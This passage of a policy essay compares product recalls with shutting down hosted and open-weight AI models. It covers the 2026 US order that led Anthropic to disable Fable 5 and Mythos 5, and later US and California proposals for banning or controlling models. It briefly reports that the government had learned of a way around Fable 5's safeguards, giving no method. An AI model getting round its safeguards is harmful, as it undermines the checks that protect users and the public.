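| A list of owners | State registration of cars | Logins for downloads, though mirrors and derivatives have separate users |
| A number on each item | Vehicle identification number | A file hash for exact copies, and comparison of weights for many derivatives |
| Repeated personal contact | Calls and home visits over Takata airbags | Direct messages to hosting companies and redistributors |
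| A replacement worth having | Refund or another phone for the Note 7 | A corrected model that is at least as good at ordinary work |
| Limits on use | Airlines' ban on the Note 7 | A rule that hosting companies must stop serving the faulty model |
| Remote disabling | The update that stopped phones charging | None for a model that runs offline |

US law on rental cars offers a precedent for limiting the use of recalled products. Since 2016, larger rental companies have had to repair a recalled car before renting it out again, while federal law still lets dealers sell used cars with unrepaired faults. Congress put the duty on companies that have many cars and can easily look up recalls. Lawmakers could put a similar duty on companies such as Featherless that serve one copy of a model to many customers.

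All these recalls concern faults that endangered the owner or the owner's family and that no owner wanted, such as the risk of a Takata airbag exploding. The rates are therefore a guide for recalls of models with backdoors, but not for recalls meant to remove abilities that holders want to keep.

### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Both ran on the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards in some areas, according to techyes' *Anthropic fable mythos ban ai shutdown* (2026). The models were hosted, so customers had no copies of the weights.

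Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received a letter from the US government. The government cited national security and ordered the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

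Anthropic turned Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off for everybody to be sure of complying with the US order, presumably because it could not quickly check every user's nationality. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the government did not order a general shutdown. Both models were off by the evening of 13 June.

As a recall, this was a complete success. It took about a day, while carmakers spent a decade recalling Takata's airbags, and no customer had to do anything. If the models had been as dangerous as the government feared, the speed might have prevented serious harm.

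But there is reason to doubt that they were. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the concern. The company understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had seen a demonstration in which the method found a few minor, already known software flaws, and said that other public models could find them too. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, and the government may have had evidence it did not share.

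Anthropic complied but objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over a narrow weakness. It agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. Users who had done nothing wrong, including hospitals, programmers and security teams, lost access to the model while the two sides argued.

Defenders of open weights see this as a reason to have copies that nobody can revoke. If Fable 5 had been an open-weight model, the government could have stopped Anthropic from distributing it further, but a security team with its own copy could have carried on using it. Users with their own copies can also carry on if a developer goes bankrupt, raises its prices or replaces a model with a worse one. This benefit is real, but it exists for the same reason that a dangerous model is hard to recall. Any technical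 method that let a developer disable every copy of a dangerous model would also let a government do this to a harmless one.

The protection is only partial, because many people use open-weight models through a hosting company. Few users of GLM-5.3 have a machine that can run it, and an order to hosting companies would cut off most of those who don't. The best protected are people who run smaller models at home and organisations that own powerful computers, including well-funded criminal groups.

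Governments and companies can reduce the harm from mistaken shutdowns of hosted models in other ways. Anthropic's other models stayed online, so customers who had prepared to switch models could use those. A law could also require the government to give reasons for a shutdown order and let a court review it quickly. These measures would protect ordinary users without giving attackers a permanent copy, but they depend on the government following its own rules.

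### American proposals for open weights

In August 2026 the US government's voluntary safety review of powerful AI models apparently did not cover open-weight ones. Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, criticised the omission in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026). Some officials had suggested restricting Chinese open models, partly through export controls, because they suspected Chinese companies of training them on the outputs of American models. Nvidia and a group of smaller technology companies campaigned against the proposed restrictions. MacCarthy thinks they were right to oppose a general ban but wrong to seek an exemption from safety reviews.

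MacCarthy would ban only the models that fail a review. The technology journalist Tony Peng, whom he quotes, objects that people share published weights around the world within minutes, so a US ban would stop only law-abiding companies and researchers. MacCarthy answers that anyone who wants such a model must get it from a platform like Hugging Face or run it on the servers of a company like Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and US law can reach those companies.

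That is largely true of GLM-5.3, but not of a model the size of Gemma 4 31B, which people can download from a peer-to-peer mirror and run on a home computer.

Cloud companies also differ in how much they know about their customers' models. A company that offers a list of models can delete one in minutes, but a company that rents out bare machines doesn't normally know which files its customers load onto them. To enforce a ban, it would have to scan customers' disks for matching weights, and a hospital with patient records on the same disks might reasonably object.

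MacCarthy compares the ban to laws against guns, pirated films and child sexual abuse images, which governments enforce even though some people break them. The comparison is partly fair, because a ban doesn't have to stop everyone to be worthwhile, and a dangerous model would be harder to find if only criminals offered it. But unlike a gun, a model can be copied without limit, so a ban does less to limit a determined group's supply. It would also take the model away from defenders, who are more likely than attackers to obey. MacCarthy regards computers and companies outside US jurisdiction as the main weakness, and proposes cooperation with China.

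In September 2026 Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. Mills reports that it would set up a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A daily penalty makes sense for a hosted model, because the company can stop the violation by switching the model off. If a law treated the continued circulation of an open-weight model as a violation, the developer could owe $91 million after a year for something it could not stop. Congress would need to say which copies a developer is responsible for.

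California's legislature had already faced this problem with SB 1047, a bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have required developers to be able to completely shut down any model that cost more than $100 million to train. After supporters of open models objected, the bill's sponsor limited this duty to models and derivatives that the developer controlled. The original duty would in effect have banned the release of open weights at that scale, because no developer could have met it. Under the narrower version, the developer of an open-weight model could have complied by switching off its own servers, even though everyone else's copies would have kept running.
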